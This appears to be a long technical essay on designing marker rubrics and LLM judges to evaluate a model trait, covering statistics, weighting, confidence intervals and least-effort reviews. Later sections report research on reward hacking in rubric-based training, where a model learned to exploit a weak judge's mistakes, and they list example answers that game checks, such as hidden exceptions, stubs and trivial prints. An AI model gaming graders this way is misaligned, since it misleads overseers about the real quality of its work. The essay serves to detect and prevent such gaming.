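Across seven judges, *S* was .945 and *R* was .319. The judges almost never reacted to changes that did not matter, but they missed about two-thirds of those that did, a failure that a test with only harmless edits would not have revealed.

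Averaging the two numbers would hide this. A judge that gives every claim the same verdict has an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both average .5, though neither is useful. Judges can also differ only in how strict they are, so Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score and applied their own cut-off.

*R* should be applied to the markers together. "Opens with code" should not respond to a misspelled method, which concerns a different facet, but the markers as a set should respond whenever an edit removes the trait. The test therefore needs pairs for every facet. Chen and colleagues found that judges were 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than that it had become more certain. They could not have found this difference with only one kind of edit.

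Scores for several qualities can be similarly misleading. In *What makes the whole?* (ICML 2026), Bhat and Varma studied judges that give an answer an overall score and separate scores for its qualities, using four models, three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The separate scores accounted for 76 to 93 per cent of the variation in the overall score, as one would expect if the judge had assessed each quality and then added up the scores.

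When Bhat and Varma deliberately made one quality worse, a judge whose scores broke down neatly by quality did not necessarily respond. The scores also implied a ranking of the qualities by importance that had almost no relation to people's rankings, with a correlation between −.07 and .20. Perhaps a judge forms one general impression and chooses the separate scores to fit it. Rubric structure accounted for 17 times as much of the variation in this behaviour as the choice of model did, so switching to a better judge may not help much.

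For the coding trait, a judge's "not met" verdict on imports is convincing only if the judge gives that verdict when an import is deleted. A sensible total across twelve markers is weak evidence that the verdict can be trusted.

### Answers of equal length

If a marker correlates with the trait without being connected to it, the most likely reason is length. In the invented batch, 75 answers with the trait have short prose and 25 have long prose, while in the other group 40 have short prose and 60 have long prose. Calculating each likelihood ratio separately for short and long answers removes most of this difference.

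| Marker and prose length | With the trait | Without the trait | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with code, short | 72 of 75 | 24 of 40 | 1.6 |
| Opens with code, long | 8 of 25 | 6 of 60 | 3.2 |
| Runs as pasted, short | 65 of 75 | 6 of 40 | 5.8 |
| Runs as pasted, long | 20 of 25 | 9 of 60 | 5.3 |

"Runs as pasted" is almost unaffected, but the ratio for "opens with code" falls from 2.7 to about 1.8 when the two length groups are combined with length held constant. Part of this marker's apparent value arose because short answers tend both to open with code and to have the trait. The marker stays because it still separates the answers within each group, although the ratio of 3.2 for long answers is based on only 14 answers that meet the marker.

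Holding length constant can overcorrect. If a model writes less prose because it answers through examples, short prose is real evidence of the trait, and the correction discards some of that evidence. The adjusted ratio is better understood as the evidence the marker adds once the length is known.

The length groups also have to be narrow. To try to control for length, RewardBench, a widely used collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, required the better answer to be no longer than the other. According to Chen and colleagues, this reversed the problem, making the shorter answer the right choice in 59.7 per cent of pairs. It is safer to match answers within, say, 20 words of each other and then check that length no longer predicts the label.

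A useful baseline is how well surface features alone reproduce the labels. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the form of an answer reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of the labels in five public datasets when comparing answers in pairs. In the invented batch, "prose under 120 words" matches the labels for 75 answers with the trait and 60 without it, or 67.5 per cent of the batch. "Runs as pasted" matches 85 per cent. A more complicated marker that matched only 68 per cent would add little to counting words.

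### Fourteen behaviours and 1,101 people

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) went from defining a trait to running a test with users. They wanted to measure how far a model behaves in ways that lead people to see it as human. They took 14 behaviours from earlier research and sorted them into four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as emotions, and building a relationship with the user.

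The test covered four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model played the user in 960 conversations with each, on subjects ranging from friendship to planning a trip. Each conversation had five turns, which gave 4,800 messages per model.

The researchers labelled 13 of the behaviours with judges, as follows:

1. Three judges from different companies received a definition of one behaviour and examples of messages that did not show it. In pilot tests, adding examples that did show it had produced more false positives.
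2. Each judge wrote a short explanation and then answered whether the behaviour was present. It did this three times, and its most frequent answer counted as its verdict.
3. The behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three judges said so.

That comes to 561,600 ratings for the messages of one model. For the fourteenth behaviour, using first-person pronouns, a program simply counted the pronouns.

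The researchers also compared the judges with human labellers. A judge and a person agreed about as often as two people did, and the judges' average precision was above 85 per cent for most of the behaviours.

Ibrahim and colleagues still needed to test whether the 14 behaviours make a model seem human, so they recruited 1,101 people who knew nothing about the list. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to show the behaviours often and another to show them rarely, then confirmed with their own evaluation that the two versions differed. They randomly assigned 565 participants to talk to the first version and 536 to talk to the second. The conversations lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

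Afterwards, participants answered four survey questions about how human the system had seemed. The average score was 4 out of 5 for the version with frequent behaviours and 3.25 for the other. A randomly chosen participant from the first group would give a higher score than one from the second about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

The participants also described the system in a short paragraph, and a program called AnthroScore estimated whether the description treated the system more like a "he" or "she" or more like an "it". In the first group, the typical description was four times as likely to treat the system as human as not, compared with three times in the second. This result is much weaker. If the reported test included everyone, a random person from the first group would have scored higher than a random person from the second only about 52 per cent of the time.

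The survey is a persuasive test of convergence because it randomly assigned people to a version and asked for their impressions of new conversations. But the instructions changed all four categories of behaviour at once, so the result cannot show whether claims to have a body matter more than expressions of empathy, or whether some of the 14 behaviours have no effect. The instructions may also have changed something not on the list, such as the model's sense of humour. Separating the effects of the behaviours would require further versions that differ in one behaviour at a time.

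Both measures concern how human the system seemed, so they don't test discriminant validity. People may have rated one version higher because they liked it better. Asking how useful or pleasant the system was would have helped to rule this out.

Conversation length also matters. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. Markers tested only on single answers may therefore give different results in longer conversations. For example, a coding model might give complete code at first and fragments in later replies.

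### Markers that separate answers for the wrong reason

A high likelihood ratio does not prove that a marker belongs on the list, because it may only reflect a habit of the model that wrote most of the answers with the trait. For example, "uses a variable called `result`" could have a ratio of 4 just because that model often uses the name.

The experiment in which Qian and colleagues selected criteria using six sample answers gives an idea of how often something like this happens. They compared four sources of criteria on 750 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and did not use the sample answers in this final test.

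| Source of the criteria | Separation | Disagreement between judges | Invalid criteria | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for criteria | 0.5105 | 0.2749 | Not measured | 48.07% |
| Request for valid, discriminating and stable criteria | 0.5207 | 0.2726 | 0% | 48.44% |
| Selected on the samples | 0.5450 | 0.2510 | 17.84% | 49.00% |
| Filtered for sense, then selected on the samples | 0.5295 | 0.2626 | 0% | 49.93% |

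Asking for good criteria hardly helped. Selecting criteria using only the samples gave the best separation and the least disagreement, but filtering out invalid criteria first led to the most correct choices between the better and worse answers.

The differences in correct choices are too small to support strong conclusions. All four figures are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and with 750 requests a gap of less than two points could easily be chance. The measure of separation records only how far apart a criterion's scores for the two answers are, not which one is higher, so a criterion that preferred the worse answer every time could still do very well.

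The 17.84 per cent is the more useful result because it suggests that selecting markers by statistics alone can let in a substantial number of irrelevant ones. For the coding trait, someone should ask, before looking at any ratios, why an answer that meets the marker would be more of a working example. There is no good reason in the case of "Uses a variable called `result`", so that marker should be dropped whatever its ratio.

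### When a weak correlation should not remove a marker

The opposite mistake is to throw out a sensible marker because it correlates poorly with people's verdicts. Furuhashi and colleagues had GPT-4o write checklists for two sets of questions, then used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to score answers against the checklists. They removed one item at a time and called an item negative if the model's scores moved closer to people's scores without it.

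In the checklists that had made the model's scores less like people's, about 40 per cent of the items were negative, but most of these had only a slight effect. An item counted as negative if removing it led to any improvement, however small, so roughly half of the items would have been negative by chance if none of them had any effect.

Furuhashi and colleagues then read 102 of the negative items. More than 85 per cent were usable, and 77 per cent of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same questions. So an item could match a criterion people had written and still fail to bring the model's scores closer to theirs.

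The researchers take this as a sign that the human scores were inconsistent, which is plausible because the experts agreed so little in one of the two datasets. But Qwen2.5-7B may also have applied the items badly. Or an item may have repeated what another item on the checklist already covered, in which case removing it would make no difference, however important it was.

These results fit with those of Qian and colleagues. Separation is evidence about a marker, but it is not enough on its own to justify keeping or removing it. Whether to remove a marker with a low likelihood ratio depends partly on why the ratio is low.

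A marker that is almost as common in answers without the trait as in answers with it may still be part of the trait. Suppose "the code uses any language or library the user named" holds for 97 of the answers with the trait and 94 of those without it (invented figures). The ratio is only 1.03 because almost every answer meets the marker. The marker should stay, since an answer in the wrong language is not a working example for that user, and the next model might make this mistake more often.

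The labels may also be wrong. If the labellers ran the code only on the date in the request, but the check for "The code gives the right result" tried several dates, the check would catch failures that the labellers missed. The marker would then correlate weakly with their labels, and it would make sense to improve the labels.

Sometimes a good marker gets a low ratio because the check is faulty, for example when it confuses missing imports with packages that nobody installed. The calculation should also leave out answers to which the marker does not apply, since counting them as passes would move the ratio closer to 1.

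None of these reasons justifies keeping the marker "prose under 120 words". It can be checked with a word count, it applies to nearly every answer, and many answers fail it. It identifies curt answers better than it identifies working examples, and Answer A would still show the trait if it were three paragraphs longer. The marker should go unless the people who want the trait read "rather than explanations" strictly, which would make short prose part of the definition.

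## Combining the markers into a score

Counting markers is not enough to score an answer, because someone also has to decide how much each marker matters. Suppose the markers for the ISO date question are "opens with code", "runs as pasted" and "prose under 120 words". Answer C opens with code that works, but then adds three paragraphs of background that exceed the word limit. Answer D opens with code that fails because it lacks an import, followed by one line of prose. Both answers score two out of three, but only Answer C gives the user a working example.

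### Four ways to combine markers

The strictest rule is to require everything. An answer passes if it meets every marker that applies to it, and otherwise fails.

A weighted average gives partial credit. Each marker *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets the marker and 0 if it does not. The score is

*S* = Σ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where both sums leave out any marker that does not apply. With equal weights, *S* is simply the share of applicable markers that the answer meets.

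Under the third rule, some markers are required. An answer that fails any of them scores 0, and any other answer receives the weighted average of its scores on the remaining markers.

A profile lists the verdict on each marker and gives no total.

| Rule | Answer C (works, long) | Answer D (fails, short) |
|---|---|---|
| All three required | Fail | Fail |
| Average, equal weights | 67% | 67% |
| Average, "runs as pasted" weighted 3 to 1 | 80% | 40% |
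| "Runs as pasted" required, the rest averaged | 50% | 0% |
| Profile | Opens with code, runs, not short | Opens with code, does not run, short |

Requiring every marker rejects Answer C for its length, which is only evidence of the trait. This is partly a problem with the length marker, which did badly when tested against trait labels. Without that marker, Answer C would get full marks under every rule that gives a total.

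The problem with averaging is that extras can make up for a missing essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this by setting the score to 0 if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) uses different rules for different tasks. In one manufacturing task, the model earns points for the shape it produces only if the simulated cutting tool doesn't collide with anything. In a task about recreating a game, the score is the average of the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions.

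Giving markers more weight cannot always make them requirements. Suppose an answer needs at least 80 per cent to pass. For one failure to make an otherwise perfect answer fail, the marker must have more than 20 per cent of the weight, and at most four markers can have that much. Six of the twelve candidates for the coding trait are part of the trait, so weights cannot make all six required. Aich and colleagues suggest testing for this problem by calculating the highest score an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. With twelve equal weights, an otherwise perfect answer whose code gives the wrong result keeps 92 per cent.

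Requirements have a drawback too. Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for models that search the web, gives 0 to any part of a task in which a critical step scores 0. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests models on editing PowerPoint slides, rejects this rule because it gives 0 to attempts that made real progress. Its own formula gives partial credit and limits the penalty for failing non-critical criteria. This formula makes sense for measuring progress on a long task. But for deciding whether an answer has the coding trait, a 0 is less harsh than it looks, since an example that does not work is no use to the user as it stands. A developer who wants to know how close the model came can look at the profile.

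### The cost of requiring everything

If an answer must pass every marker, a single check that wrongly fails it is enough to fail the whole answer. Suppose, for illustration, that there are eight markers and each check wrongly fails 5 per cent of faultless answers. If the mistakes are independent, a faultless answer passes all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. For 95 per cent of faultless answers to pass, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.6 per cent of them.

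If the checks tend to make mistakes on the same answers, fewer faultless answers fail. In the extreme case, all eight checks fail the same 5 per cent and the other 95 per cent pass.

An easy remedy is to have a person reread the answers that fail exactly one marker. If mistakes are independent, about 28 per cent of faultless answers fail exactly one, so rereading these would raise the share of faultless answers that passes from 66 to 94 per cent. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict can also help, but only with random mistakes.

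Requiring fewer markers also helps. If code runs in a new environment, the parts that ran must have their imports and variables, so there is little need to require those two markers separately. That leaves four requirements for the coding trait: the code runs, gives the right result, has no gaps, and uses any language or library the user named. If each marker wrongly fails 5 per cent of faultless answers, 81 per cent of those answers would pass all four, compared with 74 per cent for all six markers that are part of the trait. The checks for imports and variables can stay in the profile.

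### Choosing the weights

Equal weighting, the obvious default, makes the score depend on how finely the trait is divided. The twelve candidates include three for each of four facets. Adding three more about economy would raise that facet's share of the score from 25 to 40 per cent, even though nobody had decided that economy mattered more. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which scores financial spreadsheets on up to 129 criteria, prevents this by giving each category a fixed weight and dividing it among the criteria in that category. Individual weights range from 0.08 per cent for the file extension to 10.36 per cent for the accuracy of the final calculation. Finance experts set these weights by judgement, which seems hard to avoid.

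With equal weights, some faults also count several times. A missing import fails the markers for imports, running and the right result, so the answer scores 75 per cent. Code that runs but swaps the day and the month fails only the marker for the right result and scores 92 per cent, though a user is much less likely to notice that fault.

In October 2026, some of the researchers behind *Rubrics on Trial* tested whether better weights improve results. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method derives the weights from comparisons:

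1. A model sees a request and its criteria, and decides which of two criteria is more important, or that neither is. It does this for every pair, in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times.
2. The researchers record each preference as a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1, and everything else as 1 to 1.
3. They calculate the weights from the table of ratios, using its principal eigenvector. If the ratios are consistent, the weights reproduce them exactly.
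4. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view. The researchers keep the new set only if it is more consistent.

For Answers C and D, suppose "runs as pasted" beats each of the other two markers by 2 to 1, and those two are equal. The weights are then 50, 25 and 25 per cent, so Answer C scores 75 per cent and Answer D scores 50.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks in which one of two answers is known to be better. With equal weights, the better answer scored higher in 58 to 81 per cent of pairs, depending on the benchmark. The method's weights raised this share by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking a model to write down all the weights at once is simpler but has little benefit, since it changed the equal-weights result by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately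 for each benchmark, which may overstate its gains. With another judge, one of the gains fell to 0.3 points.

Qian and colleagues found that the rule for combining verdicts into a score made little difference. They kept the criteria and the judges' verdicts the same and changed only the rule. A model rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and the simplest rule divided each rating by the total to get a weight. The other rules combined scores up the tree of headings, gave less weight to criteria that overlapped statistically, or did both.

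| Scheme | DeepSeek as judge | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Combined through headings | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Adjusted for overlap | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Headings and overlap | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because even the simplest scheme in the table has unequal weights, so Qian and colleagues never tested equal ones. Yang and colleagues did, and nearly every alternative performed slightly better. Together, the results suggest that rough weights are a little better than equal ones, and that refining them brings small and unreliable gains. Both experiments concern which of two answers is better, so they provide little evidence about judging whether an answer has a particular trait. For a dozen markers, it is probably enough for two people to sort them into required, important and minor before seeing any model's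 results.

### Markers that occur together

The likelihood ratios from the 200 labelled answers might serve as weights. The ratio was 2.7 for "opens with code" and 1.9 for "prose under 120 words". Multiplying them suggests that an answer with both markers is 5.0 times as likely to come from the group with the trait.

The true joint ratio comes from counting the answers that show both markers. In the same invented batch, 72 of the 100 answers with the trait opened with code and had short prose, as did 24 of the 100 without it, so the ratio is 72/24, or 3.0. With even prior odds, an answer with both markers has a 75 per cent chance of having the trait. Multiplying the markers' separate ratios would put that chance at 83 per cent.

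Multiplying the ratios fails here because short answers without the trait tend to open with code anyway, so the second marker partly repeats the first. In the extreme case, entering "runs as pasted" twice under different names would raise its ratio from 5.7 to 32 without adding any evidence. Multiplying works for "runs as pasted" and short prose because those two markers are almost independent within each group. The product is 10.6, and the ratio calculated from the counts is 10.8.

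With two or three markers, the simplest method is to count how often each combination occurs in each group. With more markers, many combinations will be too rare to count, so the usual alternative is a *logistic regression*, a statistical model that estimates how much each marker adds once the others are known. Twelve markers are a lot to estimate from 200 answers, so some of the labelled answers should be set aside to test the result.

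Markers on unrelated subjects can still overlap if the same judge scores them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point, about safety tests, that pieces of evidence which all pass through one bottleneck cannot together carry more information than the bottleneck does. A judge that misreads an answer's code may get every marker about that code wrong, so five verdicts from one judge deserve less confidence than five from separate checks.

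### Markers or one overall judgement

Asking a judge directly whether the answer has the trait would be much less work than using markers. The evidence that several criteria are better than one judgement is mixed.

Some of the support comes from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to tell successful from failed attempts at command-line tasks. The paper divided success into three criteria: whether the attempt met every requirement, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of errors. Across 200 attempts, the model scored the successful attempt higher in 75.2 to 76.4 per cent of pairs with any one criterion, and in 78.3 per cent when all three were averaged.

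Using three sub-criteria instead of one gives a gain of 2 to 3 points, but some of that may come from averaging several judgements of any kind. When Kwok and colleagues repeated a judgement 16 times, accuracy rose from 74.7 to about 77.5 per cent. The result also doesn't show whether three sub-criteria work better than one overall judgement, because it compares them only with a single sub-criterion.

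Furuhashi and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They had GPT-4o and seven smaller models judge answers ten times without a checklist and ten times with one. They also tried a selective policy, which used the checklist only when the ten judgements made without it differed.

Checklists generally helped when the judges chose between two answers. Six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, and using checklists selectively brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. When the judges scored a single answer from 1 to 5, which is more like deciding whether an answer has a trait, selective use brought no significant improvement in any combination, and every judge did worst with some kind of checklist.

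These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and a model wrote a new checklist for each question, so the result may not carry over to a tested set of markers with programs doing much of the checking. Markers also show why an answer failed, a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Still, an overall judgement takes little effort to add, and the selective policy suggests having people read the answers where it disagrees with the combined markers.

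### From one answer to a model

The result for a model is its rate on triggers, but the prompts should include a separate sample of exceptions.

Suppose two models both give working examples on 85 per cent of "how do I" questions. On "why" questions, one gives code instead of an explanation 5 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent (invented figures). The second model tends to write code whatever the question, but you couldn't see this from the rate on triggers alone.

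The rate needs an interval, because another sample of prompts would give a different one. For *n* independent answers with a pass rate of *p*, the 95 per cent *Wilson interval* is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* at 1.96. If 170 of 200 answers pass, *p* is 0.85 and the interval runs from about 79 to 89 per cent.

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same result here but is unreliable in small samples. If all 20 answers pass, its interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, while the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the familiar 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one.

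### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so asking more than once is useful. But 40 prompts answered five times each provide less information than 200 prompts answered once, because five answers about parsing dates tell you nothing about how the model handles databases.

The *design effect* measures how much information is lost because answers to the same prompt are correlated. With *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between them, it equals 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was .258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

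*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case in which the prompts' pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Compared with sampling one answer per prompt, sampling two reduces the variance of the overall rate by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts.

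Miller's case corresponds to a *ρ* of one-third. If that held for the coding prompts, the same 200 answers would be worth different amounts depending on how they were spread:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Worth in independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 150 |
| 40 | 5 | 86 |

With 40 prompts, the interval around 85 per cent would widen to about 76 to 91 per cent. Two answers per prompt is often a good compromise, since it shows how consistent the model is and leaves room for more prompts. Preparing a coding prompt takes work, however, because somebody has to supply the expected result and any files the code needs.

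One can estimate the interval without knowing *ρ* in advance by resampling by prompt, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. The program draws 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all five answers to each prompt it draws. It then calculates the pass rate, repeats both steps several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the rates as the interval. Resampling individual answers would treat all 200 as independent and make the interval too narrow.

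Forty prompts are still rather few. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for a related method of correcting for repeated answers, and Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction gives unreliable intervals in small samples. Related prompts reduce the information further, so if ten of the 40 concern dates, the program should draw those ten as one group.

To compare two models, evaluators should give both the same prompts and use the difference between their scores on each prompt. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores correlate at .5, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third.

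These intervals do not account for mistakes in the checks. Suppose an answer passes if it "runs as pasted", which was true of 85 per cent of the labelled answers with the trait and 15 per cent of those without it. If all 200 of a model's answers had the trait, only about 170 would be expected to pass.

The estimated rate of the trait is (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), where *p* is the model's pass rate, *r* is the pass rate among labelled answers with the trait, and *f* is the pass rate among those without it. If *r* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.15, a model that passes 60 per cent of the time has an estimated rate of (0.60 − 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.15), or 64 per cent. The Wilson interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate, because *r* and *f* come from samples too. The estimate also assumes that the checks are as accurate on the new model's answers as on the labelled ones, which is least likely for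 a model trained on the combined score.

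## Answers that meet the markers but lack the trait

Likelihood ratios and error rates come from ordinary answers, written by models that were neither trained on the markers nor given them in instructions. Once a model is trained on the markers or instructed to meet them, easy ways of meeting them will become much more common. For example, few models would ordinarily answer the ISO date question by printing today's date. But that answer passes all three starting markers, and rewarding a model for passing does little to encourage a better one. It helps to look for such answers before a model starts producing them.

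### The least-effort review

The review looks for the laziest answer that would still pass, as follows:

1. Give a person or a model the request, the markers and the checks, and ask for an answer that meets every marker with as little effort as possible.
2. Run the checks to confirm that the answer passes.
3. Compare the answer with the purpose in the trait statement. For the coding trait, ask whether the user could run it and adapt it.
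4. If it does not serve the purpose, describe the defect in one sentence and change a marker or a check so that the answer fails.
5. Run the new version on this answer, on the lazy answers from earlier rounds and on several good answers.
6. Repeat until the laziest passing answer is itself a working example.

A weighted average gives the same credit for a marker however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on medical advice, points out that a reminder to drink water can score as much as the right decision about emergency care. The reminder takes almost no skill, so a model trained on the total score will tend to learn to meet markers like that first.

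They also found a way to detect this before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, so changes of that size mean little. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9. An answer could therefore drop its main advice, mention one more item, and score higher. The equivalent test for the coding trait is to delete the line that parses the date and see how much the score falls.

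Writing the lazy answer out in full seems to be important. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated a similar review. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is seriously flawed, a second confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric. They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written in one step gave the better answer the higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, and the full method raised this to 77.1 per cent. When the first model only described possible flaws, without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7 per cent. That version also skipped the confirmation, so the experiment cannot show which step mattered more.

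### Five lazy answers to coding questions

The simplest lazy answer is a trivial program that runs, such as the one that prints today's date. A test can catch this by replacing the date in the code with several others and checking that the result changes to match. If the test uses only one date and expects the year 2026, an answer consisting of `print(2026)` will pass. The day and month should be different numbers, because a test with 10 October can't detect code that swaps them.

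Code can also hide its own failure:

```python
from datetime import datetime

try:
    moment = datetime.from_isoformat("2026-10-07T14:30:00")
except Exception:
    moment = None
```

The method's real name is `fromisoformat`, so this call fails every time, but the program catches the error and finishes normally. Testing the result exposes this mistake, but would miss code that spells the method correctly and substitutes today's date whenever parsing fails, since that code works on every valid date. Catching it requires also testing an impossible date, such as 31 February, and checking that the user can tell something went wrong. Banning `except` would be simpler, but it would reject good answers to users who asked to skip the bad rows in a file.

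A third lazy answer puts a stub in place of the hard step. Suppose the user also wants to convert the date to their own time zone. The answer could parse the date and pass it to a function called `to_local`, which returns it unchanged. No comment marks the gap, so a judge may overlook it. The code also gives the right result if the test date and the test computer are both in UTC. Test writers should choose inputs that the hard step would change, such as a date from one time zone on a computer set to another.

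If the set still includes the marker for short prose, a model can meet it by moving the explanation into the code. The existing check counts a comment as prose only if it is longer than five lines, so an answer could pass by splitting an essay into four-line comments or putting it in a string that the program never uses. Counting all comments and unused strings as prose after the first 40 words (an invented allowance) closes both gaps and leaves room for short comments that help the user adapt the code. Dropping the marker is simpler, because it removes the incentive to move prose into the code.

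In the last example, an answer stays within the word limit by leaving out a warning. If a user asks how to delete a folder in Python, two lines with `shutil.rmtree` will do it, but they permanently delete everything inside the folder. Exempting warnings from the word limit removes the penalty for including one but gives no reason to include it, so for requests like this the set also needs a marker such as "The answer warns that the deletion is permanent". The exemption needs a limit too, or a model could present a whole essay as a warning. For example, the exemption could cover at most 30 words (an invented limit) about damage that this particular code could do.

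### Good answers that fail

Most repairs make the markers stricter, which can easily cause good answers to fail. When the RubricArmor system revised rubrics based on unconfirmed flaws, accuracy on one set of difficult conversations fell from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent, below that of the original rubrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the revisions penalised valid answers. The review should therefore end by testing the markers on several good answers, including some in an unusual form.

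For example, a user might ask how to undo their last commit in Git, a program that records versions of code. "Run `git revert HEAD`" is a good answer, but it fails every marker about code if the checks only count code in separate blocks. The checks should also accept a command within a sentence.

Sometimes the request itself is flawed. A hash is a scrambled form of a password designed to be impossible to reverse, so the best answer to "How do I get a user's password back from its hash?" explains this and perhaps shows how to reset the password. But the question looks like a trigger, and markers that require code for the stated task would fail that answer and might pass a plausible program that does something else.

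*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem using 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the questions, and Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score well. Between 8 and 26 per cent of each model's rubrics gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as an honest one. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials meant that the drug had no effect. The dishonest answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

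The exact rates are uncertain because a model also judged which answers were dishonest. For one model's rubrics on 45 of the harder questions, three versions of that check gave rates of 33, 67 and 76 per cent for the same answers.

Qin and colleagues also included 48 answerable questions, many similar to the impossible ones, to detect rubrics that reward refusal too readily. Someone testing coding markers could pair the question about recovering a password with one about checking a password against its hash, which code can do.

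Markers can also reward code that the user did not want. Exempting "why" questions keeps them out of the score, but a model trained only on "how do I" questions may still add unwanted code when it answers them, since nothing in its training discourages that. Training should therefore include "why" questions with their own marker, such as "The answer gives a reason, and any code in it illustrates that reason".

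### Training a model on a rubric

In *reinforcement learning* with a rubric, a model writes several answers to each request and a judge decides which criteria each one meets. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If some kinds of answer consistently score higher than they should, the model will gradually learn to produce more of them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. They then compared each judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

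When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. In the medical run, the share of this credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The most common mistake, made in 33 per cent of all cases, was giving credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. This is another reason to give each marker a single requirement.

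A better judge did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they could see the criteria, but preferred the original's on 78.4 per cent when they could not. Counts elsewhere in the paper, which leave out ties, give 86.3 and 82.2 per cent, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both sets clearly show the reversal.

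The ratings they gave without seeing the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest what had happened:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. They covered more but also contained more false claims and more material nobody had asked for. The judges' instructions probably exaggerated the reversal, because judges had to pay special attention to false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Those standards are reasonable, but they directly penalize the habits the model had learned.

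Mahmoud and colleagues think that the rubrics encouraged these habits by mainly rewarding answers for what they included. Criteria of this kind, which resemble presence markers, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share of the other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. These results fit their explanation but do not prove it, because they did not train a model on a more balanced rubric.

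### Judge errors, missing markers and totals

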